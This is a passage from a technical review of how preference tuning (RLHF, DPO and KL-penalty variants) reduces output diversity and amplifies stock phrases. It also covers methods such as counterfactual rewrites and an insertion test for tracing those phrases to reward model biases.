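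GX-Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for small reward differences. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as another that started out equal. They also show that the optimum can be varied or narrow whether KL is calculated over the tuned model's answers or, in the "forward" version, over the reference model's. The result depends mostly on β, the rewards and the reference model. They therefore reject the popular remedy of switching to forward KL, which many researchers expect to preserve variety.

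*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal model cannot collapse if the reference model gives every answer some probability, because the optimal model then does too. This is consistent with the earlier result because the paper defines collapse differently, as an answer's probability falling to zero. An answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ is still possible under that definition, though in practice it will never appear.

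Exaggerating the majority's preference can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If most raters choose the correct answer and a few misclick, the model should follow the majority nearly every time. But when two phrases are equally good, there is no error to remove, so exaggerating the preference only reduces variety.

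### Changing the penalty

If the penalty term causes narrowing, changing it should restore variety. Slocum and colleagues designed Soft Preference Learning to do this. They split the KL penalty into an entropy term, which rewards variety, and a cross-entropy term, which rewards answers that the reference model finds probable. Standard training gives both terms the weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, here called λ, and the optimum becomes

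π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β ÷ λ) × e^(r(y) ÷ λ)

Raising λ above β flattens the distribution over whole answers, as a temperature of λ ÷ β would. When β is 0.1 and λ is 0.2, the 52.4% preference multiplies the odds by 1.6 instead of 2.6.

Researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct on HH-RLHF with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning, then compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of diversity with three of quality, and in all nine pairings Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising the temperature of the DPO model. In two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model often reused the name "Dr. Amelia" and the same family relationship, while the Soft Preference Learning model varied both more. In 128 attempts at the hardest school maths problems, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO, although DPO was best on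 easy and medium ones.

Quality fell when λ was very high. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that flattening the reference model's probabilities makes every rare answer more common, including bad ones. Xiao and colleagues had a more serious version of this problem when they replaced the KL penalty with a pure entropy bonus. The perplexity of a small model's text, which measures how improbable the text is, rose from about 7 to 2,344, and the text no longer read naturally. To fix this, they restored the reference model's influence over improbable answers. The revised method brought the models' choices 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did.

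These experiments show that the penalty controls how varied a tuned model's output is. They do not prove that the penalty caused the original narrowing, because an entropy bonus adds variety regardless of what reduced it.

### Changing the pairs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps the DPO objective but changes which answers it compares. For each prompt, the model generates a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. DPO usually takes the best answer as preferred and the worst as rejected. DivPO instead takes the most unusual of the good answers as preferred and the most ordinary of the poor answers as rejected. A threshold determines how many answers count as good or poor.

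In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent a person's name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Before this training it chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The team generated 10,000 people from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid outputs:

| Training | Average share that were different | Valid outputs |
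|---|---|---|
| None beyond the instruct model | 24% | 46% |
| DPO | 20% | 99% |
| DivPO | 45% | 99% |
| Online DPO | 9% | 100% |
| Online DivPO | 54% | 100% |

In the online versions, the model keeps writing new answers to learn from during training. The instruct model, in the first row, is not fully comparable with the others because type/token ratios depend on sample size and it had fewer than half as many valid outputs. The trained models are comparable with each other, and DivPO's outputs were more than twice as varied as DPO's.

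In a second test, the models had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. DivPO's answers contained 58 different words, and the most common, "omniscient", appeared five times. The top five words made up about 46% of the DPO model's list and 23% of DivPO's, yet both sets of answers had the same average reward model score. Across all titles, DivPO was 74.6% more diverse than DPO at one setting and scored 6.4% lower for quality.

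The comparison shows that the choice of pairs matters as well as the penalty. DivPO succeeded by rewarding unusual answers directly, using DPO's objective and a β of 0.1. Preference tuning can therefore make a model's answers more varied if the preferred answers are rarer than the rejected ones. This suggests that a developer could make a stock phrase less common by preferring good answers that lack it, although Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this.

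GX-Chen and colleagues instead changed the rewards, giving good but rare answers just enough extra reward to make them as probable as the most common good answer. In a chat test, standard reinforcement learning increased the variety of word sequences from 0.41 to about 0.5 but reduced the variety of meaning from 0.22 to 0.19, similar to what Karouzos and colleagues found. The new rewards increased the variety of word sequences further, to between 0.54 and 0.57, but did not restore the variety of meaning.

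### Where real training departs from the optimum

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, but real training can stop short of it. Developers often stop early to keep the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, although training still moves the model towards the same optimum. A phrase that would reach 99% at the optimum might therefore be much less common in the released model.

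Training can also narrow a model more than the formula predicts. In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. At the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s should stay as it was in the reference model. With standard training, all but one run ended up producing only 1s or only 2s. Most of these produced 1s, which the reference model favoured, but apparently not all did.

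Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A model learns only from the answers it samples, so common answers get larger updates. For answers with probabilities p and advantages a, where the advantage is the reward minus the current average, they show that

rate of change of ln(p(A) ÷ p(B)) = p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

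Suppose A and B are equally good and have probabilities of 30% and 20%, while the other answers are worthless. Both have an advantage of 0.5, so A's update is 0.15 and B's is 0.10. A moves further ahead of B although nobody prefers it to B. The advantages shrink as the worthless answers disappear, which slows the process.

Sinha and colleagues' proof that collapse is inevitable covers training for reward alone, and they acknowledge that a KL penalty works against collapse. In a simple grid task with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for exploration. Dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome brought back all four regions. If language models behave similarly, a phrase could become dominant because it was slightly more common early in training.

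A model may also be unable to represent the optimum exactly. It produces every answer with the same weights, so it cannot adjust the probability of each one separately. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses tasks in which an answer is either valid or invalid. Ideally, tuning would remove the invalid answers and keep the valid ones in their original proportions. When the model cannot do this, a small β can push it towards repeating a few valid answers, because those are easier to represent.

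A published β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. The worked example uses the scale on which a one-point lead means a 73% preference. If a developer rescales the scores before training, the same β will amplify a preference by a different amount.

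## What do overused phrases reveal about the reward model?

If preference tuning makes a phrase more common, the reward model probably gave higher scores to answers that contained it. But those answers may also have been longer, more confident, more flattering or more neatly organised, so the phrase itself may not have raised their scores. To find out, a researcher has to score answers with the reward model. Most researchers who have done this tested formatting and tone, and very few tested stock phrases.

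### Running the formula backwards

For one prompt, applying the formula for the optimum to all the answers with a bundle and all the answers without it gives

change in log-odds = ln(M₁ ÷ M₀)

M₁ is the mean of e^(reward ÷ β) over the reference model's answers that contain the bundle, and M₀ is the same mean over those that don't. If the bundle appears in a share p of answers, its log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

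A bundle therefore becomes more common when the answers that contain it score well, for whatever reason. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on wording but are 0.2 higher for long answers, and β is 0.1. Half of the reference model's answers are long, and a bundle appears in 9% of the long ones and 1% of the short ones. Tuning raises the share of long answers from 50% to 88%, and this alone raises the share of all answers containing the bundle from 5% to 8%.

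In this example, the bundle still appears in 9% of the long answers after tuning, which suggests comparing answers of the same length before and after tuning. If the bundle has become more common among them, length can't be the whole explanation. The same check works for praise, lists or any other trait the researcher thinks to measure.

Average rewards can also mislead, because high-scoring answers dominate a mean of exponentials. Suppose nine in ten answers with a bundle have a reward of 0 and one in ten has a reward of 0.5, while all answers without it have a reward of 0.2. Answers with the bundle have a lower average reward, 0.05 compared with 0.2, but tuning at a β of 0.1 roughly doubles the bundle's odds.

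The formula covers only the change during preference tuning, so it can't explain a phrase that was already common after SFT.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the fullest public account of a company tracing a verbal habit to a reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%.

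The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The rate per response was therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy's system prompt could explain part of this, since it told the model to be playful with language. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

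This is strong evidence that the reward favoured outputs with goblins in them, but weaker evidence that it favoured the word itself. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage playfulness. The published account doesn't say how large the score differences were, or how the score changes when "goblin" is replaced with a plainer word.

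OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The same weights produce output with and without the prompt, so a habit learned in one setting can easily spread to the other. It can also spread when model outputs end up in later training data. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

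GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Anyone who studied only GPT-5.5's output would have had no reason to suspect that personality as the cause.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding tool. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after Nerdy's retirement. But users lost access to Nerdy's system prompt at the same time, so the fall doesn't show how much of the effect came from the reward and how much from the prompt.

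The origin of the goblin habit is still unclear. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have started before GPT-5.1, and users had reportedly noticed it by April 2025. The Nerdy reward may therefore have amplified an existing habit.

Outsiders could have counted mentions of goblins and compared personalities, but only OpenAI could check the reward scores. Even with that access, the company didn't find the cause until after it had released GPT-5.4.

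### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct way to learn what a reward model favours is to change one feature of an answer and score both versions. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why comparing average scores isn't enough. If the negative answers in a dataset also have more typos, a reward model that only penalises typos will seem to prefer a positive tone.

Having a language model rewrite each answer brings a similar problem, because it tends to change other things as well. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it has been told to change. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite every answer twice. A positive answer becomes negative and then positive again, and the score difference is

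effect of positive tone = reward of second rewrite − reward of first rewrite

Both versions have now had their typos corrected, so the correction cancels out. The method gives an unbiased estimate if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to the feature's effect. For a stock phrase, a researcher would also have to check that the rewriting model hadn't put the phrase back into the version that should lack it.

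Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to test five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made 100 pairs of answers for each feature and scored them with four reward models, all trained on the same preference data. They also collected three human judgements of every pair and took the majority.

The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. This rate was over 50% for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for structure, because people liked structure too. Three commercial language models tested as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

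A small imbalance in the training data may explain some of these errors. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it, and the answer with structure 65.5% of the time when only one had it. On the matched pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

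A reward model can exaggerate a slight pattern in the judges' choices, and tuning can then exaggerate it further. An overused phrase may therefore reflect the reward model's errors more than anyone's taste. This could help explain why Juzek and Ward's raters had at most a slight preference for text with the words that Llama overuses.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Average conflict with human judgement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Conflict over vagueness fell by 22.8 points, but conflict over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4% because the training overcorrected.

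### Reward models differ

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made pairs of answers that were identical except for one pattern, with 200 pairs for each pattern. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the answer with the pattern, counting a tie as half:

| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Exclamation marks | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 80.5% | 88.75% |
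| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 77.75% | 85% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr Beta | 37.5% | 50% | 72% | 21% |

Affirmative tone is the pattern closest to a stock phrase, and the judges disagree completely about it. If a chatbot starts to sound more affirmative, we can't conclude from that alone that its reward model favours this tone, because several of these judges would have penalised it.

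A reward model can also favor individual words. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that one reward model preferred answers containing the keyword "AI" 76.9% of the time, while four outside reward models more often preferred the version without it.

Length is another example. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths, using correct answers of about 171 words and longer versions of about 477. An older model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A phrase common in long answers could therefore become more frequent after training with one of these reward models and less frequent after training with another.

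Fein and colleagues also tested a fixed phrase by beginning some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". When the correct answer had the hesitant opening, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant wrong ones. This is close to a test of a lexical bundle, since "I'm not entirely sure" is a four-word sequence. But the phrase also makes the answer less certain, so the models may have penalised any expression of doubt rather than this particular wording.

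Finally, the team checked whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, they measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A stock phrase might therefore raise an answer's reward because it belongs to a style the reward model favours. However, the correlations are weak, and the answers also differed in quality.

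### From a biased reward to a changed model

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues next tested whether a biased reward model changes what a tuned model writes. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. It scored the version with a list higher in 51% of matched pairs, so it was almost neutral. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one didn't. The share rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%.

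Next, they used the baseline and three biased reward models to choose DPO training pairs from five answers to each prompt. Reward models with a stronger bias towards bold text or lists produced language models that used that formatting more. Because the researchers changed only the reward model, this is good evidence that the reward caused the difference. The effect was larger when the language model kept writing new answers during training.

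But the baseline reward model also made the language model use more lists, even though the reward model had shown almost no preference for them in matched pairs. Perhaps lists tended to appear in answers that scored well for other reasons, just as the bundle in the worked example appeared in long answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues didn't test this, and with 200 pairs, they could have missed a slight preference for lists. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a reward model favors a feature just because the feature became more frequent.

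Further evidence comes from removing a bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes how to edit the last layer of a reward model so that it responds less to chosen attributes. Language models trained with the edited reward models were less wordy and less sycophantic.

Removing a reward for a stock phrase would be harder because each phrase is rare. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This worked less well for bold text than for lists because many training batches contained no bold text. Skipping those batches solved most of the problem, and the preference for bold text fell from 89% to about 54% with little loss of accuracy. Most bundles are rarer than bold text, so a researcher would probably need to add examples of them.

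### Scoring every word

A researcher can search for whatever a reward model scores highest without starting from a suspected feature. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. One small model's highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder".

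The rankings differed greatly, even between reward models from the same developer. The models also tended to overvalue frequent tokens, which fits the idea that preference tuning favours typical text.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama initially favoured words about agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, or connection with others. These differences came from the underlying language models and faded as the reward models learned from more preference data. A reward model may therefore favour some wording that its judges did not prefer.

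Researchers cannot score every possible bundle, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2.7 × 10²⁰ four-token sequences. Christian and colleagues searched for longer high-scoring sequences with an algorithm that improves a sequence step by step. But a sequence that scores well as a complete answer may add nothing to a real one, and a bundle such as "a testament to the" would be a poor complete answer to any question.

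A reward model that gives sensible scores to unfinished answers could show where in an answer the score changes. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains such a model and tests it on answers to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" scores highest. In "It is Rome", the score drops during the filler words, then rises sharply at "Rome". The same method could show whether the score rises during a stock phrase, although part of any rise might come from what the phrase suggests about the rest of the answer.

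### Features in preference data

Another approach, used in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is to look for patterns in the preference data. The researchers studied seven datasets, representing the difference between two answers as a list of numbers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break this list down into 32 features, of which about four were active in each pair. A language model then described the features in words, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

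Some of the features are traits that stock phrases might accompany:

- In Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points.
- In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, optimistic framing without criticism raised it by 12 points.
- On Reddit, a definite, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points.
- In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points.

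On average, the features captured 67% of a reward model's advantage over guessing. Movva and colleagues point out that the features are correlated with the judges' choices but may not have caused them.

The method is unlikely to detect a single stock phrase because it works from the meaning of the whole answer, which hardly changes if "a testament to the" becomes "clear evidence of the". It is better suited to finding the broader traits that a study of phrases needs to control for.

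Sparse features inside a language model may be closer to rhetorical frames. *SparseRM* (2025) lists ten features of Gemma 2 9B that help separate preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They include "Concluding or summarizing statements", which resembles closing lines that restate the point, and "Negation or disagreement", which resembles "not X but Y". However, negation may be useful on TruthfulQA, because a good answer often has to reject a false idea. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds similar features into a reward model, so a researcher can trace each score to a few of them.

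Features found this way still need testing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to suggest which features a reward model responds to. GPT-4o then adds a suspected feature to rejected answers while keeping their meaning and quality, and the reward model trains on the new pairs. The training made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues.

For a known phrase, it is simpler to count how often judges chose the answer that contained it. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this for several contrasts in four preference datasets, controlling for length. An odds ratio above 1 means that judges were more likely to choose an answer with the pattern:

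| Dataset | Judges | "rather than" | "not only … but" | "instead of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.31 |

People favoured "rather than" more than the GPT judges did, so these figures don't support blaming the phrase's overuse on automated judges alone. But answers that contain it may be more precise or better reasoned, and the analysis controls only for length.

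A preference for honest answers is another possible explanation. UltraFeedback's creators gave models randomly assigned instructions, many of which asked for a particular quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, but lowered the odds of "not only … but" by 32%. Judges who reward honesty could therefore make some of these contrasts more common without noticing them. However, the models date from 2023, and the experiment changed only their instructions and not their training.

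### The insertion test

The best way to isolate a phrase's effect on the reward would be to insert, remove or paraphrase it while keeping the answer's content and length the same. The researcher would score both versions with the reward model and check whether the difference in score predicts how much more common the phrase becomes after preference tuning.

For "a testament to the", one pair could be

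- "The bridge is a testament to the skill of its builders."
- "The bridge is clear evidence of the skill of its builders."

Both sentences have 11 words and make nearly the same claim. The complete answers should come from the reference model, because the formula averages over its answers. Several paraphrases of each phrase would help, since any single one might sound odd. Swapping pairs of ordinary synonyms would show how much rewording alone changes the score.

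If d is the reward of the version with the phrase minus the reward of the paraphrase, the optimum predicts that

change in ln(probability with phrase ÷ probability with paraphrase) = d ÷ β

A researcher with access to both models' weights can calculate the left side directly for each pair, then count the phrase in new answers. The sample should include bundles that became rarer or stayed the same, because a sample of only those that became more common couldn't show whether the reward difference predicts which bundles increase.

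The test would also show how much of a phrase's rise in frequency its own reward explains. Suppose d is 0.05, β is 0.1 and a phrase goes from 2% of answers to 10%. Its own reward would raise its log-odds by 0.5, which would bring it to only about 3.3% of answers. The actual rise in log-odds is about 1.7, so roughly 70% of it must come from something else, such as length, praise or imperfect training.

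Zamaraeva and colleagues have done much of the first half of this test for "rather than". They took 424 sentences from research papers and made two other versions of each. One left out the "rather than" clause, and the other replaced it with a clause of the same length that contained no contrast. Four reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family scored each version as a reply to a request for the paper's next sentence. The table shows the average differences in reward:

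| Reward model | Original − clause deleted | Replacement − clause deleted | Original − replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

Deleting the phrase without replacing it would have greatly overstated how much "rather than" raises the reward, because the replacement clause produced 54% to 70% of the same gain. The original still scored higher than the replacement in 67% to 71% of cases, and differences in sentiment didn't explain this. For three of the four reward models, the clauses that annoyed one annotator raised the reward more than those that didn't. The other annotator's labels showed no such difference.

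The replacement clauses had the same length but different content, so the remaining difference could come from what the original clause said. A paraphrase such as "and not" would be a stricter comparison. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses looser insertions that change both length and meaning. It appends cautionary phrases to preferred answers and affirmative phrases to rejected ones.

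It is harder to test the second half of the prediction, the change in frequency. The GPT and Claude models that overuse "rather than" have private reward models. Tülu 3's preference data is public and slightly favours the phrase, but the model's use of it didn't clearly rise during tuning. In papers based on titles and abstracts from 2019, the rate was 0.04 per 1,000 words after SFT, 0.09 after DPO and 0.04 in the final model. In papers based on titles and abstracts from 2026, it fell from 0.44 to 0.22 and then 0.21. Each version used the phrase only 21 to 26 times in all, so a modest effect could easily be missed.

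No published study appears to have completed both halves of the test for lexical bundles. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues came closest, but they studied bold text and lists. Their design would also work for phrases, and it uses a separate reward model, which avoids a problem with ordinary DPO. A model trained with ordinary DPO has only an implicit reward, which researchers calculate from the difference between its probabilities and the reference model's, so using that reward to predict the same difference would be circular.
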